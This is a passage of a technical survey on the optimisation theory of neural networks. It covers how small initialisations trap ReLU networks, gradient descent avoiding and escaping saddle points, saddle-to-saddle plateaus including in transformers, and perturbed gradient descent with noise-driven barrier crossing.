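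Even after a suitable push, the loss would take a long time to drop noticeably. Near the line, a small neuron's relative growth rate is at most the largest value of S for input weights of length 1. This is about 0.0306, reached when the neuron's kink is at the middle point. At that rate, a neuron takes ln(1000)/0.0306, or about 230 time units, to grow from 10⁻³ to order 1. The original growth towards the line took only about 10, because its rate was ‖D*‖ ≈ 0.715. With a step size of 10⁻³, these times correspond to about 230,000 and 10,000 steps. The experiment lasted 2,000 time units, enough for even a neuron of size 2 × 10⁻⁶ to grow to order 1, so it would have revealed a useful neuron if any had remained after alignment.

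### Why this does not contradict the infinite-width theorems

Several well-known theorems seem to imply the opposite. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) represent an infinitely wide network as a distribution of neurons over possible weights. They prove that if gradient flow on this distribution converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided the starting distribution is spread out enough and the model meets certain smoothness and scaling conditions.

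The idea behind the proof also explains the trap. At any limit that is not a global minimum, an extra neuron pointing in some direction would lower the loss. If the network has neurons in every direction, some already point that way. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's weights by c multiplies its output by c², so the gradient on these neurons increases with their size and they grow exponentially, which means the network could not have been converging to that limit. The argument fails on the three-example data because early alignment leaves no neurons in the useful directions.

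The kink in the ReLU causes the loss of coverage. Just inside the boundary where an example switches on, positive neurons turn towards the example at a definite speed, while dead neurons just outside do not move, so a gap opens at once and nothing fills it. With a smooth activation function, the speed changes gradually across the boundary, so neighbouring neurons follow one another and no range of directions empties in finite time.

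A smooth distribution of infinitely many training examples has a similar effect, since each example then contributes only an infinitesimal pull. Wojtowytsch (2020) uses this in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* to extend the theory to ReLU networks. He shows that a distribution of weights that covers every allowed direction at the start keeps covering them throughout training. His condition on the starting weights is |a| ≤ ‖w‖, with the offset counted in w, while Boursier and Flammarion need |a| ≥ ‖w‖. Balanced starts satisfy both conditions, so the decisive difference is that Boursier and Flammarion use three training examples, while Wojtowytsch assumes a smooth distribution of them.

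The outcome depends heavily on dead neurons, which leaky ReLUs avoid by multiplying negative sums by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. A leaky neuron still moves when all its sums are negative, and some turn so slowly that at any time there are neurons still passing through the useful directions. Boursier and Flammarion find that this preserves coverage on the three-example data, and the infinitely wide network fits all the points. At a fixed finite width, the network still ends up at the line if λ is small enough. Boursier and Flammarion expect that more complicated data could trap infinitely wide leaky networks too.

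The global convergence theorems also have conditions. Chizat and Bach assume that the flow converges and do not say how many neurons a given problem needs, although their simulations behaved well at moderate widths. Wojtowytsch replaces convergence of the weights with a weaker assumption, that the pull on neurons at each setting of the weights has a unique limit. He also needs a technical condition on that limit. He verifies it for two-dimensional inputs, but it may fail from dimension 8 upwards. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the theory to common smooth activations such as GELU, SiLU and tanh, and to a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate words to one another. The result still assumes that the flow converges and that the starting distribution covers the whole space of weights.

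### When alignment leaves enough directions

Small starting weights do not always lead to a trap. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* considers classification with two labels, where inputs with the same label are less than 90° apart and inputs with different labels are more than 90° apart. When the starting weights are small and balanced, each positive neuron either dies or becomes active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and the same holds for negative neurons with the labels swapped. This takes time of order ln(n)/√μ, where n is the number of examples and μ measures how well the two classes are separated. If at least one neuron becomes active on each class in this way, the loss then falls to zero at a rate of 1/t.

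Alignment helps here because two directions are enough to classify the data, and the neurons end up pointing in those two. A perfect fit to the V-shaped data also needs two neurons with different directions, but alignment leaves only one direction. The theorem for separated classes requires individual starting weights to shrink like one over the square root of the width, and Boursier and Flammarion use the same factor in their starting weights.

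When the inputs are all at right angles to one another, the number of extremal vectors grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of examples, so neurons may still point in many different directions after alignment. But inputs can all be at right angles only if there are no more examples than input dimensions. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that in typical low-dimensional problems, the number of directions does not grow with n. If so, adding examples would eventually make a perfect fit impossible. They expect such failures in classification too, but leave the question open.

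### More data, a worse fit and better predictions

*Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) proves that this happens when the answers are a linear function of a d-dimensional input plus random noise. A sufficiently wide network can fit every noisy answer exactly. But once the number of examples exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, gradient flow from small weights very probably ends at a nearly linear function that doesn't fit the noise. The result holds at any width, though the probability that it fails includes a term that shrinks as the network widens.

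With so many examples, the extremal vectors concentrate around two opposite directions, set by the true linear function and the spread of the inputs. The positive neurons align with one direction and the negative neurons with the other, and each group then fits the least-squares solution on its own half of the data. All neurons start with |a| ≥ 2‖w‖, so they are strictly dominated, and the run provably converges to a local minimum, as it does on the three-example data.

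The poor fit to the training data is an advantage here. The expected error of a least-squares fit exceeds the unavoidable noise by an amount of order d/n, which vanishes as n grows. A network that fits every noisy label typically keeps some extra error however much data it has. Getting stuck therefore prevents the network from fitting the noise, even without early stopping.

The theorem needs restrictive assumptions, including that the inputs are symmetrically distributed and keep away from the boundary where the true linear function changes sign. An experiment dropped the boundary condition and the requirement of dominated neurons. It trained a network of 10,000 neurons, starting from small Gaussian weights, on Gaussian inputs of dimension d = 5. Although the network has 60,000 weights, it stopped fitting the data perfectly once the training set reached around 3,000 examples. With larger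 training sets, its error on new data was close to the noise level and only slightly above that of least squares. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons were poorly aligned with the least-squares direction (a cosine below 0.9 in absolute value). With 5,000 examples, 91% were well aligned, and the rest later grew to fit individual data points, which lowered the training loss slightly.

Further experiments with GELU activations, with the Adam optimiser and with a more complex target function gave similar results. GELU is smooth, so an infinitely wide network would keep neurons in every direction. The result with 10,000 neurons suggests that a finite network can still have too few neurons in the directions where they are needed.

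Early alignment may not be the only cause. The finite steps of gradient descent could also make perfect fits unstable, so that training cannot settle at them. Instability cannot be the whole explanation in the Boursier and Flammarion experiments, because the network still failed to fit the data at very small step sizes. Image-generating diffusion models also stop reproducing their training data once the dataset is large enough, but it is unknown which mechanism is responsible.

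## Do randomly started runs end at saddles, or only slow down near them?

Gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not end at a strict saddle, but it can spend a very long time near one. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved the first claim for a wide class of smooth losses in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016). Their theorem does not bound the time a run spends near a saddle, which depends on how close the run comes to it and how flat the loss is there.

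### Why a random start misses a strict saddle

Lee and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The loss has continuous second derivatives.
- Its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L·d, for some fixed number L.
- The step size η is constant and smaller than 1/L.
- The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so every set of zero volume has probability zero.

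Under these assumptions, gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. If all saddles are strict and there are at most countably many of them, a run that converges ends at a local minimum with probability one, though that minimum may be spurious.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at the origin. One step of gradient descent replaces x by (1 − η)x and y by (1 + η)y − ηy³. As with x² − y², the run converges to the saddle if y starts at exactly zero, but any other small y grows. The set of starting points that lead to the saddle therefore has zero area.

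Near a general strict saddle, one step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, apart from smaller terms. This factor exceeds 1 when λ is negative. The stable manifold theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, shows that the saddle has a neighbourhood B such that any run that stays in B forever lies on a smooth surface through the saddle. The smaller terms can curve this surface, but it still has one dimension for each eigenvalue that is zero or positive. Since at least one eigenvalue is negative, the surface has fewer dimensions than the whole space and therefore zero volume.

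A run that converges to the saddle may start far from B, but after some number T of steps it stays in B and therefore lies on the surface. Its start belongs to the set of points that T steps carry onto the surface. This set also has zero volume, because a step with η < 1/L can be undone. If two different points p and q landed in the same place, then p − q would equal η(∇f(p) − ∇f(q)), but the length of the right-hand side is at most ηL‖p − q‖, which is less than ‖p − q‖. The inverse step is also smooth, and smooth maps send sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The union of these sets over T = 0, 1, 2 and so on is countable, so it has zero volume too.

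Larger steps can break this argument. Suppose a loss behaves like ½x² − ½y² near the origin but has slope y/η in the y direction whenever y is between 1 and 2, where η is the step size. One step then takes every such y to y − η·(y/η) = 0, so a strip of starts lands exactly on the line y = 0, which leads to the saddle.

### Weaker assumptions and other optimisers

Even very small networks violate the Lipschitz assumption. The two-weight chain with loss (1 − ab)² has curvature 2b² along a, which grows without limit as b increases. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) drops this assumption and proves that gradient descent with a fixed step size avoids strict saddles for almost every step size, large or small. In the strip example, the strip collapses only if the step size matches the slope exactly, and otherwise keeps a positive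 width.

Musat and Boumal's main result concerns backtracking line search, which tries a step size and shrinks it by a fixed factor until the loss falls far enough. The accepted step size depends on the current weights and can jump when they change slightly. Musat and Boumal modify the method to keep its latest step size while the gradient is small. If a run converges, its step size eventually stays constant, so the usual theory applies to its final phase. Each earlier step used one of countably many step sizes, so the argument about undoing steps still works.

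Saddles in networks are often not isolated. In a ReLU network, the rescaling symmetry behind the conservation law turns one saddle into a curve of them. Musat and Boumal credit Panageas and Piliouras with extending the theorem to non-isolated saddles soon after it appeared. The extension works because countably many of the neighbourhoods B cover all the saddles.

Many training runs lower the step size over time. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026), by the same two mathematicians, covers step sizes that shrink to zero. As the step size shrinks, the growth factor near the saddle approaches 1. With step sizes 1/k and a negative eigenvalue −γ, the displacement after k steps grows only like k^γ, whereas a constant step size would give exponential growth. The displacement still grows without limit, so the run cannot converge to the saddle. The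 proof replaces the single surface with a sequence of surfaces, one for each step, all with zero volume.

Lee, Panageas and colleagues (2017) extended the original theorem to block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time, and to mirror descent, which measures distances between weights differently. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) covers a method that updates one randomly chosen weight per step. It assumes that the strict saddles are non-degenerate, so it does not apply to the curves of saddles just described, and none of these results covers Adam.

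### ReLU networks

Kinks complicate the proof because the Hessian may not exist and a single step may not be invertible. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, deal with both problems for networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a straight line as the target. Their loss is the integral of the squared error over an interval of inputs. Where the loss has no gradient, they let the update use any value in its place. They also prove a version of the stable manifold theorem that allows a non-invertible step at the saddle, provided the step's derivative matrix is invertible at almost every point.

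They conclude that gradient descent almost surely avoids most saddles of this loss. The word "most" is needed because they can establish strictness only for some of the saddles in an earlier classification. From the same classification they derive a threshold on the final loss. For an even N, almost every step size and almost every start, a run that converges to a loss below

s²ℓ³ / (12(N − 1)⁴)

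in fact converges to zero loss, where s is the slope of the target line and ℓ is the length of the interval.

For the target y = x on the interval from 0 to 1, two neurons give a threshold of 1/12, which is the loss of the best constant function. So a two-neuron run that converges to a loss below 1/12 must fit the line perfectly. With ten neurons the threshold drops to about 0.000013, so the guarantee is of little use for a run stalled at an ordinary loss. The result does not cover finite training sets, where the loss has many more kinks.

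### What the theorem leaves open

Non-strict saddles can attract a positive volume of starts, as in the earlier x³ example, and Musat and Boumal's line search does not prevent this. But not every non-strict saddle attracts a positive volume. In the three-weight chain with loss (1 − abc)², gradient flow conserves a² − b² and b² − c². Both are zero at the origin, so only starts with |a| = |b| = |c| can converge there, and these starts have zero volume.

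A programmer can also choose a start that random initialization has probability zero of producing, such as the all-zero start, which a ReLU network without offsets never leaves. Two neurons that start with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, even with random batches, because both gradients are computed on the same batch. A network whose hidden neurons all start identical can therefore do no better than a single neuron, however wide it is. The balanced starts that end at a saddle in the one-neuron network also have probability zero.

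The theorem also applies only to runs that converge, so it doesn't cover the ImageNet runs described earlier, whose gradient never shrank. It gives no upper limit on how long a run stays near a saddle before leaving.

### How long leaving takes

Suppose the Hessian at a strict saddle has a negative eigenvalue −γ, and let y be the displacement along its eigenvector. The loss changes by −½γy², so gradient flow obeys y′ = γy. A displacement that starts at ε grows as εe^(γt) and reaches 1 at time

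t = ln(1/ε)/γ.

Gradient descent multiplies y by 1 + ηγ at each step, so it needs about ln(1/ε)/(ηγ) steps if ηγ is small.

With γ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the run needs ln(10⁶)/0.1 ≈ 138 time units, or about 13,800 steps, to reach y = 1. The loss curve looks flat for most of this time. After 90% of it, y has reached 0.25 and the loss has fallen by about 0.003, compared with 0.05 at the end. Starting a million times closer to the saddle, at ε = 10⁻¹², only doubles the time needed. If the curvature is ten times smaller, the run takes ten times longer.

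The formula ignores higher-order terms, but these matter little while y is small. For ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², where γ = 1, the exact flow starting from y = 10⁻⁶ reaches y = ½ after 13.3 time units, compared with 13.1 for exponential growth alone.

A random start is seldom very close to a saddle. If the displacement y is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, it falls within ε of zero with probability about 0.8ε, so the probability of waiting longer than t is about 0.8e^(−γt). With γ = 0.1, the probability of waiting longer than 138 time units is less than one in a million. If k directions curve downward, a long wait requires the displacement to be within about ε of zero along all of them, which has probability roughly proportional to ε^k.

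An unlucky random start is therefore unlikely to explain a long plateau at a single strict saddle. Usually something else brings the run close to the saddle or makes the loss near it very flat. A run can also leave one saddle in a direction that takes it very near the next. Musat and Boumal cite a 2017 construction by Du and others in which a set of starting points with positive volume needs exponentially many steps to escape, though adding noise can remove this delay.

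### Depth makes the saddle at the origin flatter

Small starting weights put every run close to the stationary point at the origin, where all weights are zero. A chain of D weights shows how greater depth makes the loss flatter there. Suppose all the weights have the same positive value w and the loss is ½(1 − w^D)², which is about ½ − w^D near the origin. Moving every weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.01 at depth two, but only by about 0.00001 at depth five.

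The slope along each weight is −w^(D−1)(1 − w^D), so small weights grow at the rate w′ ≈ w^(D−1). For D = 2 this is exponential growth. For larger D, growing from ε to 1 takes about

(ε^(2−D) − 1)/(D − 2).

| Depth D | Growth near the origin | Wait from w = 0.1 | Wait from w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | w′ = w | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | w′ = w² | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | w′ = w³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | w′ = w⁴ | 333 | 333,000 |

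Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds 2.3 time units to the wait at depth two and multiplies it by a thousand at depth five. Large starting weights avoid most of this delay. Growing from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 1.3 time units at depth two and 2.6 at depth five.

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the same law for full ReLU networks. Multiplying all the weights of a D-layer network by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c^D, so near the origin the direction of the weights settles first and their length then grows. The paper uses the term "escape direction" for a direction along which the weights move straight away from the origin. From a starting length ε, the time to escape along such a direction scales as ln(1/ε) at depth two and as 1/ε^(D−2) at greater depth. Adding layers never lowers the highest possible escape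 speed, but when the starting weights are small enough, the power law still makes deeper networks take longer to escape.

Bantzis and colleagues also describe the network as it leaves the origin. Along the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one, meaning that each passes on little more than a single combination of its inputs. In layer ℓ, the second-largest singular value is smaller than the largest by a factor of at least order ℓ^(1/4). The first layers can be more complex, and they give a small dataset for which the first matrix has rank two. Their results cover only the departure from the origin, and they conjecture that the network then visits further saddles of increasing complexity.

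### From saddle to saddle

A network that leaves the origin in such a simple form approaches the best fit that this form allows. If the fit is imperfect, the run may be near another saddle, where it slows again before the network becomes more complex. The loss curve then alternates between plateaus and sudden drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) traces this idea of saddle-to-saddle training to 2021 papers by Jacot and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Jacot and colleagues studied linear networks, where a simple form is one with low rank.

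In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why many kinds of network have saddles and paths between them. They measure a network's complexity by its number of units, which may be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (the small filters of image networks) or attention heads. Any stationary point of a network can be turned into a stationary point of a wider one, for instance by giving the extra units zero weights. In the wider network, this point is often a saddle, because activating the extra units could lower the loss.

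The paths come from constraints that gradient flow preserves. Units with equal weights keep equal weights, and a unit with zero weights keeps them if they make its output zero for every input. While such constraints hold, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. If a small push at a saddle breaks exactly one constraint, the network behaves as if it had one more unit, and the flow moves toward a stationary point of this larger network.

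Zhang and colleagues prove these facts for a general layer, but their arguments for why training should stay near such paths are partly heuristic and use simpler models. In a linear network with one hidden layer and small starting weights, the weights can grow in several directions determined by the data. The growth rate in each direction is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and answers. With starting weights of size 10⁻⁴ and rates 2 and 1, the faster part reaches order 1 after about ln(10⁴)/2 ≈ 4.6 time units, when the slower part is still about 0.01. The network is then close to a rank-one solution. If the two directions do not interfere, the slower part needs another 4.6 time units to reach order 1, which produces a second plateau. With equal rates, both parts grow together and this plateau disappears.

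In networks where a unit's output is quadratic in its input weights, the separation comes from the starting weights instead. Growth roughly follows w′ = w², which amplifies differences in starting size. Suppose two units start at 0.011 and 0.010. When the larger reaches 1, after 89.9 time units, the smaller is at about 0.1. The 10% difference has become tenfold, and the network temporarily has only one large unit.

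Zhang and colleagues tested the account on six small networks, including linear, ReLU and convolutional ones. Each run plateaued partway through training, with the weights arranged as the theory requires at a saddle where the network's function needs only one unit. The runs then converged to a two-unit solution.

Kumar and Haupt study homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without offsets, in which multiplying all weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. They consider saddles at which some hidden neurons have all their incoming and outgoing weights equal to zero. They prove that gradient flow stays near such a saddle for a long time if it starts close enough. During that time, these neurons' weights stay small but converge in direction, much as they do near the origin.

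Kumar and Haupt have only experimental evidence for what happens after the escape. In their experiments, gradient descent moved close to another saddle with the same kind of structure, and neurons that had stayed near zero during the escape remained near zero until it got there. Proving that this pattern continues throughout training is still an open problem, especially for deep networks. They nevertheless used the pattern to design a training method that starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights and trains again.

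### A plateau on the way to overfitting

In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) kept training networks after they had learned the target. Each network had two hidden tanh neurons and no bias terms, and the target function was 2 tanh(x), which one neuron can represent. They drew 100 inputs from a Gaussian and trained for two million steps, once with exact labels and once with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to the labels.

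The runs first slowed on a plateau, near a region where the network could be replaced by a smaller one. They then moved slowly past weights that represent the target. When the training labels were noisy, the runs settled at weights that fit the noise slightly better than the target weights do. Maleknia and Sato call this sequence a saddle-saddle-attractor scenario and report fewer unstable directions near the target weights than on the plateau.

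The loss is nearly flat at the second "saddle", but this is not strictly a saddle because the gradient is not zero. Maleknia and Sato prove that, with noisy answers, the weights that represent the target almost surely have a nonzero gradient. Their main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the weights with the lowest training loss are unique apart from relabelling neurons and flipping signs. The theorem does not rule out spurious local minima elsewhere, so the evidence that almost all runs reach the lowest loss comes from the simulations. Maleknia and Sato present the sequence of saddles as a conjecture.

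### Many inputs, slow starts

Runs can also start near saddles even when their initial weights aren't small. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) analyses a single neuron with N input weights, which form a vector of fixed length 1. The inputs are mixtures of N independent hidden features, and the neuron learns without labels to respond to one of them. The landscape has 2N solutions, one for each feature and sign. It also has about 3^N saddles, which occur wherever several weights have equal size and the others are zero.

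With many inputs, a random weight vector is almost at right angles to every feature. Its overlap with the nearest feature, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is about √(2 ln N / N) for N inputs, which is 0.30 for 100 inputs and 0.04 for 10,000. The useful part of the gradient shrinks faster, as the cube of the overlap if the features are symmetrically distributed and as its square if they are not.

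Noise lengthens the delay by forcing a smaller step size. Each update uses a single random example, so it also moves the weights in N − 1 useless directions, and smaller steps limit this drift. If d is the overlap, μ the useful gradient and σ the size of the noise, the best possible gain per example is proportional to μ²/(Nσ²d). Adding up the time from the starting overlap gives a learning time proportional to N³/(ln N)² for symmetric features and N²/ln N for asymmetric ones.

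Going from 100 to 1,000 inputs thus makes learning take about 440 times longer in the symmetric case and 67 times longer in the asymmetric one. Brito's simulations, averaged over 100 runs for each size, followed the predicted curve for asymmetric features. The model has one neuron and no labels, and Brito leaves supervised networks to future work.

### Plateaus in transformers

When transformers are trained, the loss often plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this in small models trained on tasks with known solutions. In their main experiment, a transformer with one layer and one attention head received 16 numbers and had to copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They trained it with Adam on a new batch of 256 sequences at every step.

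The model quickly learned to copy the first number, and then its loss barely changed between steps 50 and 150. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the outputs repeated their neighbour, and the internal vectors for different positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95. While the loss was still flat, attention slowly shifted towards the correct inputs, and both the repetition and the alignment began to decrease.

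Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention was the bottleneck. When they multiplied the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the beginning, the model learned faster and the cosine peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they fixed the attention weights and the embedding weights (which turn input symbols into vectors) at their final values, the rest of the network learned without a noticeable plateau. Fixing the other layers' weights this way did not help.

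These findings are consistent with slow learning near a saddle, but Gopalani and Hu did not show that there was one. They measured attention, repetition and similarity, which don't show whether the gradient is close to zero or the loss curves downward. They point out that saddle-to-saddle explanations of transformer plateaus rely on assumptions such as diagonal attention matrices and vanishingly small starting weights.

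They found similar symptoms early in the training of language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average cosine rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These figures do not locate a saddle either.

The clearest evidence for a saddle comes from a much simpler model, one of Zhang and colleagues' six networks. It used linear self-attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into proportions. During its plateau, one attention head had large weights and the others had weights near zero, which matches a saddle that the theory predicts. Each head's input weights had only two dimensions, so the network was far simpler than a language model.

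Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, assume that flat saddles slow the training of large language models. They compare AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with Muon, an optimiser that makes each matrix of updates nearly orthogonal. In their theory, the time Muon needs to escape a saddle does not grow with the size of the weight matrix, while AdamW's grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of entries. But their first assumption already includes the existence of a saddle. When they trained a language model with 160 million weights, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, with fewer sudden jumps in the gradient. This could have happened for many other reasons, so the experiment does not show that a saddle slowed AdamW.

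## What does adding noise do at a saddle, and what does it do at a local minimum?

At a strict saddle, a tiny random change to the weights almost always gets training moving again. At a local minimum, gradient descent undoes any change that stays inside the basin of attraction, and weak continual noise can take an extremely long time to move the weights out. Both statements assume noise that is equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. SGD noise doesn't meet this assumption, and at a high learning rate it can even pull a run into a saddle.

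### Perturbed gradient descent

The avoidance theorem for random starts puts no limit on how long a run stays near a saddle. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, obtained such a limit by adding occasional kicks. Their algorithm, perturbed gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Take ordinary gradient descent steps while the gradient is above a small threshold.
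2. When the gradient falls below the threshold, save the weights and add a random displacement, drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r.
3. Take a fixed number t of ordinary steps without another kick. If the loss is then not clearly lower than before the kick, stop and return the saved weights. Otherwise continue.

The analysis assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz with some constant L, as in the avoidance theorem, and that the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant ρ, so moving the weights by a distance s changes the Hessian by at most ρs. The second assumption limits how much the curvature near a saddle can change before the run has had time to leave.

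The algorithm looks for a second-order stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. If all saddles are strict, these points are the local minima. In practice the algorithm finds an approximate one, where the gradient norm is at most ε and no eigenvalue is below −√(ρε). With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, a point with a downward curvature of 0.01 can still qualify.

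Jin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns an approximate second-order stationary point after at most a constant times

(LΔ/ε²) · log⁴(dLΔ/(ε²δ))

steps. Here d is the number of weights and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Plain gradient descent needs up to LΔ/ε² steps just to find a small gradient, so avoiding saddles costs only the logarithmic factor. For example, if LΔ/(ε²δ) is 10¹⁰, going from a million weights to a trillion multiplies the bound by about 3.6. An earlier method by Ge and others, which adds noise at every step, had a bound that grows at least as fast as d⁴, or by a factor of 10²⁴ in this example.

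The comparison assumes that L and ρ do not grow with the network. Long and colleagues, whose theory of Muon came up in the previous section, assume that one such constant grows like the square root of the matrix width. They also describe the escape time of perturbed gradient descent as polynomial in the dimension, but the bound is only polylogarithmic when L and ρ are fixed.

### Why a kick rarely lands in the stuck region

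Suppose a run has reached a strict saddle whose most negative eigenvalue is −γ, with eigenvector e. Jin and colleagues divide the ball of possible perturbations into points from which t steps of gradient descent lower the loss enough and a "stuck region" from which they don't. For ½x² − ½y², the stuck region is a straight strip around the line y = 0. In general, the changing Hessian bends it into something like a thin pancake. Its exact shape is unknown, but the proof only requires it to be thin.

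If gradient descent starts from two points in the ball that differ only by a small displacement along e, the gap between the two runs grows by a factor of about 1 + ηγ per step. A stuck run can't have moved far, because a step of length s lowers the loss by at least s²/(2η). But the gap soon becomes too large for both runs to have stayed near the saddle, so at least one must have escaped. This argument holds whenever the two points start at least δr/(2√d) apart. Any line parallel to e therefore meets the stuck region only within a stretch of length δr/√d.

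In high dimensions, such a thin layer fills at most a fraction of about 0.4δ of the ball. The layer's volume is at most δr/√d times the area of the ball's widest cross-section, and the ball's volume is about r√(2π/d) times that area.

The layer has to be this thin because a random kick in d dimensions has a component of only about r/√d along e. Gradient flow then takes about ln(√d/r)/γ to move a distance of 1. With a million weights, the factor √d adds only 6.9/γ to this time.

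The size of the perturbation matters just as little. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) proves that even infinitesimal perturbations are enough to leave approximate strict saddles. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) extends the thin-layer argument to losses whose gradient and Hessian are not Lipschitz everywhere, which works because the proof only concerns points near the saddle. This brings the theory closer to neural networks, where even the two-weight chain has unbounded curvature.

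### A row of saddles that takes exponential time

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth loss on which gradient descent without added noise, from an ordinary random start, needs a number of steps exponential in the dimension d to get near a minimum. Perturbed gradient descent, which adds noise, needs only polynomially many.

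Their loss makes the run pass d saddles in turn. Near the first saddle, the loss falls along the coordinate x₁ and rises along all the others. Once x₁ is large enough, the run comes near a second saddle, where the loss falls along x₂, and so on. But x₂ shrinks towards zero while the run is near the first saddle, so the run arrives at the second saddle very close to the line that leads into it.

Suppose that near each saddle the loss falls as −½x² along the escape coordinate and rises as 3⁄2·x² along the coordinates that the run will need later. If all coordinates start at 0.1 and the run leaves each saddle when the escape coordinate reaches 1, gradient flow takes the following times:

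| Saddle | Escape coordinate on arrival | Time spent there |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| second | 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 |
| third | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 |
| fourth | 10⁻⁶⁴ | 147 |

The wait at each saddle is four times as long as the wait at the one before. The factor is (K + γ)/γ, where K is the upward curvature and γ is the downward curvature. If a kick at each saddle resets the escape coordinate to 0.01, every wait lasts at most ln(100) ≈ 4.6, and the total wait grows only in proportion to the number of saddles.

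This simplified loss jumps at the borders between neighbourhoods. Du and colleagues join the pieces with polynomials, add mirror images so that the saddles lie in the interior, and extend the function to the whole space. With their constants, the factor is 3.72. Gradient descent needs at least 136,000 steps (about 3.72⁹) to pass ten saddles, and about 69 billion to pass twenty. In their simulations with five and ten dimensions, each plateau of plain gradient descent was longer than the last by a constant factor, while the plateaus of the perturbed version stayed about equally long.

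This result is a worst case, and Du and colleagues note that gradient descent may do well on losses with special structure. A real network's plateaus need not lengthen in this way. In the two-layer linear network of the previous section, the slower direction kept growing during the first plateau, so the second was no longer than the first. Du and colleagues expect that SGD can also take exponential time in the worst case, unless its noise has some minimum strength in every direction.

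### Non-strict saddles

The guarantee for perturbed gradient descent does not cover non-strict saddles, because they are already second-order stationary points. At the origin of the three-weight chain, the algorithm may stop and still meet its guarantee. A random perturbation can help the run escape, but its size matters much more than at a strict saddle. In this chain, a perturbation ten times smaller makes escape take about ten times longer.

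The direction of a kick can matter too. Guo, Han and colleagues (2020) return to the example x³ in *Escaping Saddle Points Efficiently with Occupation-Time-Adapted Perturbations*. A run that has reached the saddle from the right escapes if it is kicked to the left but returns to the saddle if it is kicked to the right, so uniformly random kicks fail half the time.

Guo and colleagues make a kick more likely to succeed by using the weights' earlier values to choose its direction. For each weight, they count how many earlier values were above and below the current one, then kick more often towards the side with fewer. In their experiments on small image-classification networks, this method escaped saddles faster than uniform kicks, Adam and several other methods, but their theorem guarantees only that it reaches a second-order stationary point.

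### Kicks and barriers at a local minimum

At a local minimum, whether spurious or global, perturbed gradient descent kicks the weights, the following steps bring them back, and the algorithm stops because the loss has not fallen. The kicks are very small, with a radius below 1% of ε/L, and a kick shorter than the distance to the edge of the basin cannot escape it. For example, the loss ¼y⁴ − ½y² has minima at y = 1 and y = −1 and a barrier between them at y = 0, so gradient descent undoes any kick from y = 1 that is shorter than 1. Likewise, in the one-neuron network, gradient descent never revived the neuron after a kick shorter than c/√2.

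Continual noise can cross a barrier by chance, through a run of small pushes in the same direction. The standard model adds Brownian motion W to gradient flow,

dy = −F′(y) dt + √(2T) dW,

where T is the strength of the noise. If each gradient descent step uses a gradient with independent noise of variance s², then T is about ηs²/2. In one dimension, Kramers' law gives the average time to cross from one minimum to the other as

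τ ≈ 2π / √(F″(min)·|F″(top)|) · exp(ΔF/T),

where ΔF is the height of the barrier, and F″(min) and F″(top) are the curvatures at the starting minimum and at the top of the barrier.

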